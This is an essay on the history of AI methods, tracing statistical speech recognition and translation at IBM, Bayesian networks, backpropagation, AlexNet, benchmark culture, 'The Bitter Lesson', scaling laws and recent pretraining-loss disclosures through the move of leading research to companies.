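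"Right" is four times as common, so a program that ignored the neighbouring words would wrongly choose it. But "write" follows "please" 8 times in 200, or 0.04, and "soon" follows "write" 3 times in 100, or 0.03. Multiplying these gives 0.0012. "Right" follows "please" 0 times in 200, so its product is zero.

A probability of zero is too low, though, because "Please right the chair" is good English and this program could never transcribe it. Jelinek's group dealt with the problem by mixing in less specific counts. If the program takes 90% of each probability from the pair of words and 10% from how common the second word is overall, "right" after "please" gets 0.1 × 400/100,000 = 0.0004 instead of zero. The full scores become about 0.00098 for "please write soon" and 0.0000018 for "please right soon", so the correct phrase still scores more than 500 times higher.

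IBM's own model used runs of three words, so it could also give credit for "right the chair". If $f$ is the frequency in the collected text, the formula is

$$P(w_k\mid w_{k-2},w_{k-1})=\lambda_3 f(w_k\mid w_{k-2},w_{k-1})+\lambda_2 f(w_k\mid w_{k-1})+\lambda_1 f(w_k)$$

where the three $\lambda$s add up to 1.

Chomsky had argued since the 1950s that such models could not capture what people know about grammar, and *Inaccessible Neural Language Models Could Reinvigorate Linguistic Nativism* (2023) holds that this argument set back probabilistic work in linguistics. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, quotes Chomsky's 1969 verdict that the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless" notion, and adds that most experts in language processing and AI agreed. Chomsky had a point about grammar. In "the dogs that the man in the red coat feeds are hungry", "are" has to agree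 with "dogs", and no run of three words contains both. But Jelinek wasn't trying to describe grammar, and a program can usually choose correctly between "write" and "right" using a very crude estimate of what people tend to say.

The harder problem was finding text. *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013) describes the search, in which both men took part. The group wanted natural English with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, and so did the children's books that the group paid typists to copy out. Patents on lasers finally gave them 1.5 million words with a small enough vocabulary. A far larger collection came from the antitrust suit that the US government brought against IBM in 1969. During the 13 years of the case, IBM had hundreds of operators type the witnesses' depositions onto punched cards, which came to about 100 million words.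 John Cocke, a colleague at IBM, used to test a collection's breadth by looking for words such as "hacksaw" and "pickle", and only the depositions passed.

IBM adopted statistical methods before the data existed and then went looking for it, a point Green (2026) stresses in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, a review of Li's history of the subject. This order of events conflicts with the common idea that the methods took over because data had become plentiful.

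By 1984 the group had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary that transcribed sentences read aloud from IBM's office correspondence. They called it Tangora, after a typist who managed 147 words a minute in 1923. Speakers had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices. Accounts of its speed conflict. Jelinek wrote that the group had promised its managers something close to real time by 1984 and delivered it, while Haigh wrote in a history for Communications of the ACM that a mainframe worked overnight on each sentence.

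### Translation by people who knew no French

In about 1987, while Jelinek was on holiday, some of the group started working on translation. The Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings in English and French, which gave them another 100 million words of English with matching French text. They kept the same formula and treated a French sentence as a garbled version of an English one.

The researchers did not tell the program which French word went with which English word, so it started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then calculated how probable each way of pairing the words in a sentence and its translation was, recounted the word translations, giving more weight to the more probable pairings, and repeated the process. Words that repeatedly appeared in matching sentences gradually became more probable translations of each other.

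*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) describes a program that gave "bravo" a probability of 0.992 as the French translation of "hear". No dictionary would give that translation, but it was right for the program's training text, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

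The translations were poor. With an English vocabulary of 1,000 words, the system matched the official translation on 4 of 73 test sentences, and its makers judged 48% of its output reasonable. Still, one of the makers could correct all of the output with 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch. The group sent its first results to a conference in 1988. The conference accepted the paper, although an anonymous reviewer objected that by 1950 experts had universally recognised the statistical approach as mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science".

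Jelinek liked to joke that his system got better every time he fired a linguist, which makes the group sound more hostile to linguistics than it was. Brown and Mercer said they "just didn't know any linguistics". They took a two-week course in French, and Mercer compiled a computer-readable table of 12,000 French verbs. The group used grammar only where it improved the output. Jelinek had hoped, for instance, that parts of speech would help the speech system predict the next word, but they didn't.

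DARPA did much to spread the methods. It paid for some of IBM's translation work, brought speech and language researchers together in workshops from 1989 to 1994, and had teams test their systems on shared tasks. Green reports Li's view that statistical systems won partly because they were the type "that could be tested most effectively". Koch and Peterson similarly trace the influx of statistical methods across AI to the government's demand for measurable progress. By about 1992, mainstream language research had moved from hand-written rules to statistics.

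### Bayesian networks

Pearl worked on a problem that arose within AI, where expert systems often had to reason from uncertain evidence. Their builders attached confidence scores to the rules and combined the scores using their own formulas. Ordinary probability theory seemed to need far too many numbers. A set of $n$ yes-or-no facts has $2^n$ possible combinations, so a full description takes $2^n-1$ probabilities, which is 31 for five facts and over a million for 20.

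Most facts, however, affect each other only through a few others. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, plus a small table for each fact that gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. Pearl set out the theory in a 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, explained it to AI researchers by means of the author's dog. The dog is likely to be in the back yard if the family has gone out, or if it has bowel trouble. The family is out with probability 0.15, the dog has bowel trouble with probability 0.01, and the rest is in one table:

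| Family out? | Bowel trouble? | Probability that the dog is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
| Yes | No | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | 0.97 |
| No | No | 0.30 |

Suppose Charniak comes home and finds the dog outside. The probability that the family is out and the dog is outside is 0.15 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.135. The probability that the family is in and the dog is outside is 0.85 × (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.30) = 0.261. So finding the dog outside raises the chance that the family is out from 0.15 to 0.135/(0.135 + 0.261), or 0.34.

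Now suppose he learns that the dog has bowel trouble. The two numbers to compare become 0.15 × 0.99 = 0.149 and 0.85 × 0.97 = 0.825, and the chance that the family is out drops back to 0.15. The illness is enough to explain why the dog is outside, so the dog being outside is no longer evidence that the family is out.

If-then rules handle this badly. "If the dog is ill, it is probably outside" and "if the dog is outside, the family is more likely to be out" are both sensible rules, but a program that chains them will conclude that the family is more likely to be out when the dog is ill.

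With three facts, the network saves little, needing six numbers rather than seven. Charniak's full example has five facts and needs 10 numbers rather than 31, and a version twice the size needs 21 rather than 1,023. Even with these savings, Charniak warned that some networks with only tens of facts could take too long to evaluate.

Bayesian networks were a comfortable way for a field used to explicit knowledge to become statistical, because building one was a lot like building an expert system. An expert could name the facts, draw the arrows and supply the numbers, and a colleague who disagreed could point to the table that looked wrong. Pearl had complained that when a rule-based system gave a bad answer, it was hard to find the rule at fault. He kept the field's interest in what experts know but dropped the assumption that they know it for certain. Pearl (1986) wrote that the knowledge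 behind people's inferences is mostly "subjective, uncertain and incomplete".

The field took a few years to accept Pearl's ideas. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft recalled in Communications of the ACM that at the first conference on uncertainty in AI, in 1985, people who shared Pearl's outlook were seen as outside the mainstream. In 1991 Charniak said that Bayesian networks were to researchers on uncertainty what theorem proving was to logicians, but that the ideas had not spread much further. By 1995 the networks had a prominent place in what became the standard textbook, and in 2011 Pearl won the Turing Award.

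Pearl got the idea for Bayesian networks from a connectionist, the psychologist David Rumelhart. In *Questions and Answers*, Nilsson's tribute to Pearl, Pearl credits Rumelhart's 1976 paper on reading. It argued that readers combine expectations about meaning with evidence from the page, and Pearl wanted a form of probability that could pass information in both directions like that. In his 1985 paper *Bayesian Networks*, Pearl offered the networks as a way to achieve the aims of connectionist models. A year later, Rumelhart helped publish a quite different way to achieve those aims.

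### Backpropagation

In 1986 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in *Nature* how to train a network with layers between its inputs and its outputs. Cardon and colleagues list earlier versions of the method from 1970, 1974 and 1985, but the 1986 paper made it widely known.

With the perceptron's on-off units, a small change to an early weight usually had no effect on the answer, and then at some point the answer flipped, so there was no way to tell whether a change was heading in the right direction. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as their total $z$ goes up:

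$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With smooth units, a small change to any weight makes a small change to the final error, and calculus gives its size.

Take the smallest possible case, with one input of 1, one middle unit and one output unit. The weight $w_1$ into the middle unit is 0.4, and the weight $w_2$ from there to the output unit is 2. The middle unit's output $h$ is $\sigma(0.4)=0.599$. The output unit's total is twice that, about 1.197, so its output $y$ is $\sigma(1.197)=0.768$. Say the target $t$ was 0. The error signal at the output is the same as in Schmid's tagger:

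$$\delta_y=y(1-y)(t-y)=0.768\times0.232\times(-0.768)=-0.137$$

There is no target for the middle unit, and this is where Widrow and Rosen's groups had got stuck. Backpropagation sends the output's error signal back along the connection between the two units, multiplied by the weight of that connection and by the slope of the middle unit:

$$\delta_h=h(1-h)\,w_2\,\delta_y=0.599\times0.401\times2\times(-0.137)=-0.066$$

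The first weight then changes by the step size $\eta$ times the input times $\delta_h$. With $\eta$ at 1, it falls from 0.4 to 0.334. The second weight falls from 2 to 1.918 by the older rule. When the network runs again, its output is 0.754, a little closer to 0 than before. If a middle unit feeds several later units, the program adds up one such term for each connection. It repeats the step for each additional layer, so a single backward pass gives the change for every weight.

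Backpropagation has no equivalent of Rosenblatt's theorem, though. It only reduces the network's error from wherever it starts, and it may not reach the lowest possible error.

From the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs used the method to train networks to read handwritten digits, using ZIP codes from the US Postal Service. Yann LeCun's network detected the same small patterns, such as the end of a stroke, all over the image by reusing one small set of weights at every position, a technique called convolution. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1989 that their network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 different weights. This mattered because a network with fewer weights needs fewer training examples, and the whole collection had just 9,298 digits. In 1996 the company NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines.

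### Why networks stayed marginal

Banks had a product that used neural networks to read cheques, but from about 1995 to 2007, according to Cardon and colleagues, conferences turned down papers on neural networks and institutions mostly stopped supporting the work. The main exception was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when LeCun came to his laboratory as a guest professor, nobody wanted to have lunch with him.

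By this time the opposition came from other people who worked on learning from data, and most of them preferred support-vector machines, which appeared in 1992 (also at Bell Labs). In its simplest form, a support-vector machine separates two kinds of example with a single boundary, as a perceptron does. A perceptron stops at the first setting of the weights that works, whereas a support-vector machine finds the setting with the largest $\gamma$, which in the proof of Rosenblatt's theorem measured how clearly a setting separated the pictures. To get a curved boundary, the user chooses a formula for how similar two examples are.

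Support-vector machines had several advantages over neural networks. Training one is a convex problem, which means that the error is shaped like a single bowl and the computer is sure to find the lowest point. Two researchers with the same data and settings therefore get the same answer. A neural network's result depends on its random starting weights, and its builder also has to choose the number of layers, the number of units in each and the size of the training steps. Support-vector machines also had theorems that limited their likely error on new examples, and they did very well on small data sets, which were the only kind most laboratories had.

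So this preference was reasonable in the 1990s. The same vision researcher said that only five laboratories in the world knew how to train deep networks. He also remembered LeCun presenting a ten-layer network that did no better than existing methods.

But people made too much of convexity. It guarantees that the computer will find the best boundary of the kind the user has chosen, but even that boundary may not be able to tell a rhinoceros from a hippopotamus. Like the Mark I, a support-vector machine learns only the last step, and somebody has to choose the features or the measure of similarity in advance. The method also scales badly, because its standard form compares examples in pairs. Ten thousand examples make about 50 million pairs, and a million make 500 billion.

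LeCun pressed this argument in a 2007 talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He gave it at a Vancouver hotel, where the group held its own meeting because NIPS, the main conference on neural computation, had rejected its papers. LeCun said that the field had caught "convexitis", and that if a method keeps working without a theoretical guarantee, the theory needs to change.

With larger data sets and faster chips, neural networks soon produced results that were more persuasive than a talk. In 2009 researchers trained networks up to 70 times faster by running backpropagation on graphics cards. That summer Hinton took the method to Microsoft and applied it to speech recognition, which IBM had worked on earlier. In a few months he and two students matched a system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade.

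### The argument over method

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, had described the underlying disagreement in 2001 in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He estimated that 98% of statisticians began with a simple model of how nature produced the data, fitted it, and drew conclusions from the fitted numbers. The other 2% treated nature's workings as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted new cases well. Breiman sided with the minority, arguing that if the simple model is wrong, the conclusions describe the model rather than nature.

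Breiman openly acknowledged that the more accurate models were harder to interpret. He gave decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which take a vote among many such trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. David Cox, another eminent statistician, objected in a published reply that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data. A good score on more of the same data is not much help there. Breiman had no full answer to Cox's objection, which remains the best argument for wanting to understand a model.

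Breiman's division fits the history of AI better than a contest between logic and statistics does. By 2000 academic AI researchers had largely accepted probability, but they preferred models like Pearl's, whose parts had names and meanings. Specialists in support-vector machines had already given up on readable models but still wanted proofs. Deep networks offered neither readable parts nor proofs. A researcher who knew a great deal of statistics might have doubted them in 2005 because of that knowledge.

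These communities had also drifted apart socially. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine learning specialists to help choose the papers, but few were interested.

At Google, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that simple models with a huge amount of data beat elaborate models with less. Google had published counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, 10,000 times as much text as in IBM's depositions. The IBM veterans' experience supports this argument. Brown and Mercer left for a hedge fund in 1993, convinced that progress would come from cleverer ways of using the earlier words in a text. Twenty years later they were surprised to hear that Google simply used runs of five words. Philip Resnik, a former intern of theirs, told the same workshop how depressing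 it was to spend a year on an idea and then find that doubling the training data would have helped more.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira were right about data but only half right about models. They advised people to learn from unlabelled text, as pretraining does today. They also advised keeping all the data instead of reducing it to a fixed set of numbers, but neural networks do reduce it that way.

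Chomsky was still unimpressed by statistical work on language in 2011. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, he said it used a notion of success that was new to science, in which a program succeeds by approximating unanalysed data. He compared it to filming swarms of bees and calculating what they would probably do next. He said this might well give better predictions than bee scientists can make, but that bee scientists aren't trying to make such predictions.

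Norvig, by then Google's director of research, answered in an essay that search engines, speech recognition and translation all ran on probabilities, and that describing facts accurately is part of science too. He also returned to an argument Chomsky had made in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, but neither had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would treat them alike. This is the "please right" problem, and it has a similar solution. Pereira had built a model that fell back on classes of similar words, and it assigned the grammatical version about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

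Norvig clearly had the better argument about what statistical models can do. Chomsky's remark about the bees is still a valid point about explanation, since a program that predicts sentences well may not show how children learn to speak. But for decades he had also treated it as a reason to expect little from such programs, and on that question his knowledge of language, which few people could match, misled him.

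## 2012 to 2026: deep learning wins and the leading work moves to companies

A contest in the autumn of 2012 ended the argument about neural networks for most people who built AI systems. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's graduate students in Toronto, worked with him on a network now known as AlexNet and entered it in an annual competition to recognise objects in photographs. It beat the runner-up by almost 11 percentage points. The next year Google hired Hinton and Facebook hired LeCun.

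### AlexNet

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that a group under Fei-Fei Li had started at Princeton. The group paid people to label the pictures through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs. Koch and Peterson put the data set at 1.3 million images, far more than any academic laboratory had labelled before. LeCun's 1989 network, by comparison, trained on 7,291 digits. Koch and Peterson add that a university could afford the work only because the market let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, which some of the researchers now regret.

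The contest had 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses for each picture, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong.

| Entry | Error |
|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Winner, 2011 | 25.8% |
| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3% |

AlexNet's figure makes the network look slightly better than it was, because it came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra ImageNet pictures. But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that a single network trained without the extra pictures had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

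The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used the standard approach of the time. People designed formulas to describe small patches of a picture, and the computer learned only the last step, sorting those descriptions into categories. AlexNet learned every step from the raw pixels.

Very little of the mathematics in AlexNet was new. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to LeCun's from 1989, which also used convolution and backpropagation. The main change was size, from three layers and about 10,000 weights to eight layers and 60 million weights.

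A network that deep used to be very hard to train, and one reason is easy to calculate. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of a unit at every layer it passes through. For the smooth units of 1986, that slope is $h(1-h)$, which is never more than 0.25. On the way back through seven layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal to $0.25^7$, or about 0.00006 of its original size, so the first layers hardly learn. AlexNet's units used a simpler rule:

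$$f(z)=\max(0,z)$$

The slope of this function is 1 whenever the unit is on, so the signal passes through at full strength. In a test on smaller pictures, a network with these units reached the same error about six times faster than one with smooth units. Hinton and others had already published work on such units. The newest ingredient was "dropout", which Hinton's group had described that July. It switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training picture, so the network cannot depend on a few of them.

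The graphics cards mattered more. Drawing a video game and running a neural network both require many simple multiplications that don't depend on each other, and a graphics processor can do thousands of them at once. Krizhevsky used two Nvidia cards made for gamers, with three gigabytes of memory each, and split the network between them because it would not fit on one. Training took five to six days. If the cards gave the 70-fold speed-up that researchers had reported in 2009, training on ordinary processors would have taken about a year.

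It's easy to see why this persuaded people when LeCun's talks had not. Computer vision researchers had set up the contest themselves, the organisers kept the answers to the test pictures secret, and the best error rate had fallen by 2.4 points the year before. By 2015 a 152-layer network from Microsoft had cut the error to 3.6%. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for different machine learning methods and found that the rate for neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, while the rates for the alternatives stayed flat.

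### Benchmarks in place of theory

A score could settle the matter this quickly because researchers in the field had already agreed to be judged by scores. Koch and Peterson trace this agreement to 1985, when Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, wanted to measure what the agency got for its money in speech recognition. He proposed a competition on recordings the teams had not heard. The team with the best score would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

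Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. A rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon competed against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN, a type of system that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, which surprised most people. The following year five more teams took part, and the statistical system won clearly. One speech researcher complained that the new regime was "like being in first grade again", but money was scarce and people went along with it.

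For a while, accuracy was only one of several criteria researchers used to judge work. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological analysis as well as results. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods need few. Later papers mostly replaced the curve with a table of final scores.

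Theory also lost ground because it had little to offer on large networks. In 1984 Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, had set out a framework for proving that a program will probably learn something approximately right. One standard result in it concerns a program that chooses among $H$ possible rules and finds one that fits all its training examples. The rule will have an error below $\varepsilon$ on new cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

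$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln H+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

A computer that stores each of 60 million weights in 32 bits can represent $2^{1.92\text{ billion}}$ different networks, so $\ln H$ is about 1.3 billion. Under the theorem, guaranteeing an error below 10% then takes 13 billion examples. AlexNet was trained on about one ten-thousandth of that. Its success is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't imply that a program trained on fewer examples will fail. But a researcher who waited for a guarantee would not have built AlexNet, and neither this theorem nor more refined results like it explained why AlexNet worked.

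Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained about this in 2017, when they received an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS) for a ten-year-old paper. They said that colleagues had once held them to strict standards of proof and that deep learning had become "alchemy". LeCun was furious. He did not deny that the theory was missing, but replied that sticking with methods because they come with theory was like "looking for your lost car keys under the street light". In 2020 Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, ended a paper on improvements to it with "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

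Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", meaning a field that pursues one approach and judges it by one standard. If papers are accepted for getting the best score, a young researcher's safest plan is to modify the current best model. After 2012 the most reliable modification was to make the network larger, which favoured companies with money and data. Companies also preferred predictable gains to speculative research. An unnamed scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that with more data and computing power "at least you are guaranteed" an improvement.

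They make a good case that the field narrowed. It is harder to show that the field lost anything as a result, because nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money. François Chollet, a deep learning engineer then known for his work at Google, told them that scaling was already well into diminishing returns and that training runs costing billions might bring improvements of 20%. He expected the field to look for new directions once progress stalled. Companies did find a new direction in 2024, while scaling was still going on, by training language models to reason through problems at length.

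### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known defence of scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying things and receiving rewards. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then stalls, and eventually someone overtakes them with a general method that uses far more computing power.

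His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, researchers who had tried to capture how grandmasters think were dismayed in 1997 when a machine beat the world champion mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves. The argument depends on the falling price of computation. Available computing power stays roughly the same over the few years of a typical project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing power grows enormously over decades, and methods that can use that growth win.

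Sutton named two such methods, learning and search. Search was central to the symbolic textbooks, so the essay does not favour neural networks over everything that came before.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, objected within days that people had built plenty of knowledge into the winning systems. Convolution, for example, is based on the assumption that an edge or an eye looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, and that the pixels needed to detect it are close together. AlexNet's first layer takes in 150,528 numbers and puts out 290,400. Connecting every input to every output would have taken almost 44 billion weights, but with convolution the layer needed only about 35,000.

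Language models have built-in structure too. In 2017 a team at Google, including Shazeer, published the transformer, which gets its power from an operation called attention. For each word $i$, the network computes one list of numbers $q_i$ that describes what the word is looking for, and another, $k_i$, that describes what it offers to others. Word $i$ then takes in information from every word $j$ in proportion to

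$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. Take "Fruit flies like a banana", and suppose that for "flies" the exponent is 2 with "fruit" and 0 with each of the five words' other members, including "flies" itself. Then "fruit" supplies $e^2/(e^2+4)$, or 65%, of what "flies" takes in. A network can use this to tell the insect from the verb, which a program that counted only pairs of labels could not do. Nobody tells the network that fruit matters to flies, but its designers did decide that any word should be able to draw on any other.

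Both cases count against the strong reading of Sutton's essay, that researchers should build in nothing, but they are less of a problem for a weaker reading. Earlier language networks processed words one at a time, which left graphics processors idle much of the time. Transformers process all the words of a training text at once. However, Koch and Peterson note that the work grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. The structure that lasted was the kind that let programs use more computation, and it contains very little information about grammar.

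There is even some evidence that training on more data can replace the knowledge about images that people built into convolutional networks. In 2020 another Google team applied transformers to images and left out most of that knowledge. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million.

Critics less often mention that Sutton doesn't say when general methods will win. A Stanford researcher who believed the lesson in 1966 would have stayed with neural networks and waited more than 40 years for the hardware. Sutton also chose examples in which the general method won. Other general methods, such as programs that evolve by random mutation, used a great deal of computing power without leading the field, and he doesn't explain how to identify the right one in advance.

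Sutton came to doubt that language models were a good example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but pointed out that they also absorb a vast amount of human knowledge from text. He argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what happens in the world when they act, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models have since advanced too far to be called a dead end, but part of that progress came from adding reinforcement learning to training on text, and reinforcement learning is closer to what Sutton wanted than imitation is.

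### Scaling laws

Sutton's essay didn't say how much improvement a given amount of computing power would buy. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements. They trained many language models of different sizes and recorded the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If the model gives the right piece a probability of 0.5, the loss on it is 0.69. At 0.1 it is 2.3, and at 1 it is zero. With the size of the model and the amount of text chosen well, the loss followed a simple curve:

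$$L(C)=\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

$C$ is the computing power used in training and $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, which is 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Starting from a loss of 3, the formula gives:

| Computing power | Loss | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.67 | 11% |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 29% |
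| 1,000,000 times | 1.50 | 50% |

These returns were poor but predictable, which is very useful to anyone about to spend millions on a single training run. A company can train small models, plot their results, and extend the line to estimate how well a large one should perform. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

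"Law" is too strong a word for this, though. The 2020 measurements implied that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model about five times larger and give it only about twice as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) repeated the measurements more carefully and found that size and text should each grow by about 3.2 times. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and saw 300 billion pieces of text, while its successor Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and saw 1.4 trillion. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each piece of text, so the two models used similar amounts of computing power. Chinchilla was better on nearly every test. For two years, leading laboratories had been building models that were too large for their data, because they trusted a curve fitted to imperfect experiments.

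The most recent measurements come from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He wrote that publishing it took some thought, since competitors can see from it where OpenAI stands. He described pretraining as building a compressor, which is another way of looking at prediction, because the better a program can guess the next piece of a text, the less space it needs to store that text.

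According to overfeed.news's summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 means compressing the test text into 23% less space. This modest-looking change separates a chatbot that often got school algebra wrong from a system that makes discoveries. The scaling formula predicts the loss but not what a model with that loss will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

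The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Computing power alone is unlikely to explain the change. Using the exponent that Kaplan's team published in 2020, lowering the loss from 0.9 by 0.022 takes about 1.6 times the computing power, and lowering it by 0.156 takes about 45 times. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code and Kaplan's team used text from the web. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

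So either OpenAI's methods have been improving very quickly or it had fallen behind and caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that it caught up. On this account, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 finally combined two years of research, as the company's president, Greg Brockman, has said. Further improvements could follow within months because OpenAI had plenty of unused computing power by then. Catching up would produce the same bend in the line without any lasting change of pace, and a few models released over nine months are not enough to rule it out.

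There are also doubts about the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make the earlier losses hard to compare with later ones. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely.

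But the period when pretraining loss stayed nearly flat may be the most useful part of the record for judging Sutton's argument. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. The scale is probably the index kept by the research group Epoch AI, on which 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

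Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Models that reason at length started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward correct ones. On the fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, progress was linear. This fits Koch and Peterson's argument that a field gets better at whatever it can score.

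Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing such an agreement on it. As Lorica explains, one drawback is that a company could stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

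### The move to companies

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards. No university owns enough chips to pretrain a leading model today. Koch and Peterson compared budgets for 2022 and found that the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion between them. The figures in this table, all from Stanford HAI, show what has moved and what hasn't:

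| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 87 of 95 | 1 of 95 |
| First jobs of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada, 2024 | 63% | 32% |
| AI publications, 2024 | 11% | 68% |

Five of the other seven models were joint projects between companies and universities. Epoch AI picks the "notable" models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so the count favours expensive systems and would miss a clever method that a university tested on a small network. Still, OpenAI alone had 19 of the 95. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford, one of the most productive universities, had 26 notable models, while Google had 191.

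The share of new PhDs going to companies has recently fallen, from a peak of 77% in 2022 to the Stanford HAI figure of 62.75% in 2024, as *AI in Academia*, a commentary on the index, notes. Stanford HAI says in its summary that the share "has stayed flat", but it seems to mean the number hired by companies. The total number of new PhDs grew by 22% over those two years, so for every 100 in 2022 there were 122 in 2024. Companies hired 77 of the 100, and 62.75% of the 122 is also about 77. The additional graduates went to universities.

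Universities have more trouble keeping their most successful people. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, found that the top 1% of company scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, reports that researchers who leave for a company write 65% fewer papers a year and file 530% more patents, though they become only six percentage points more likely to patent at all.

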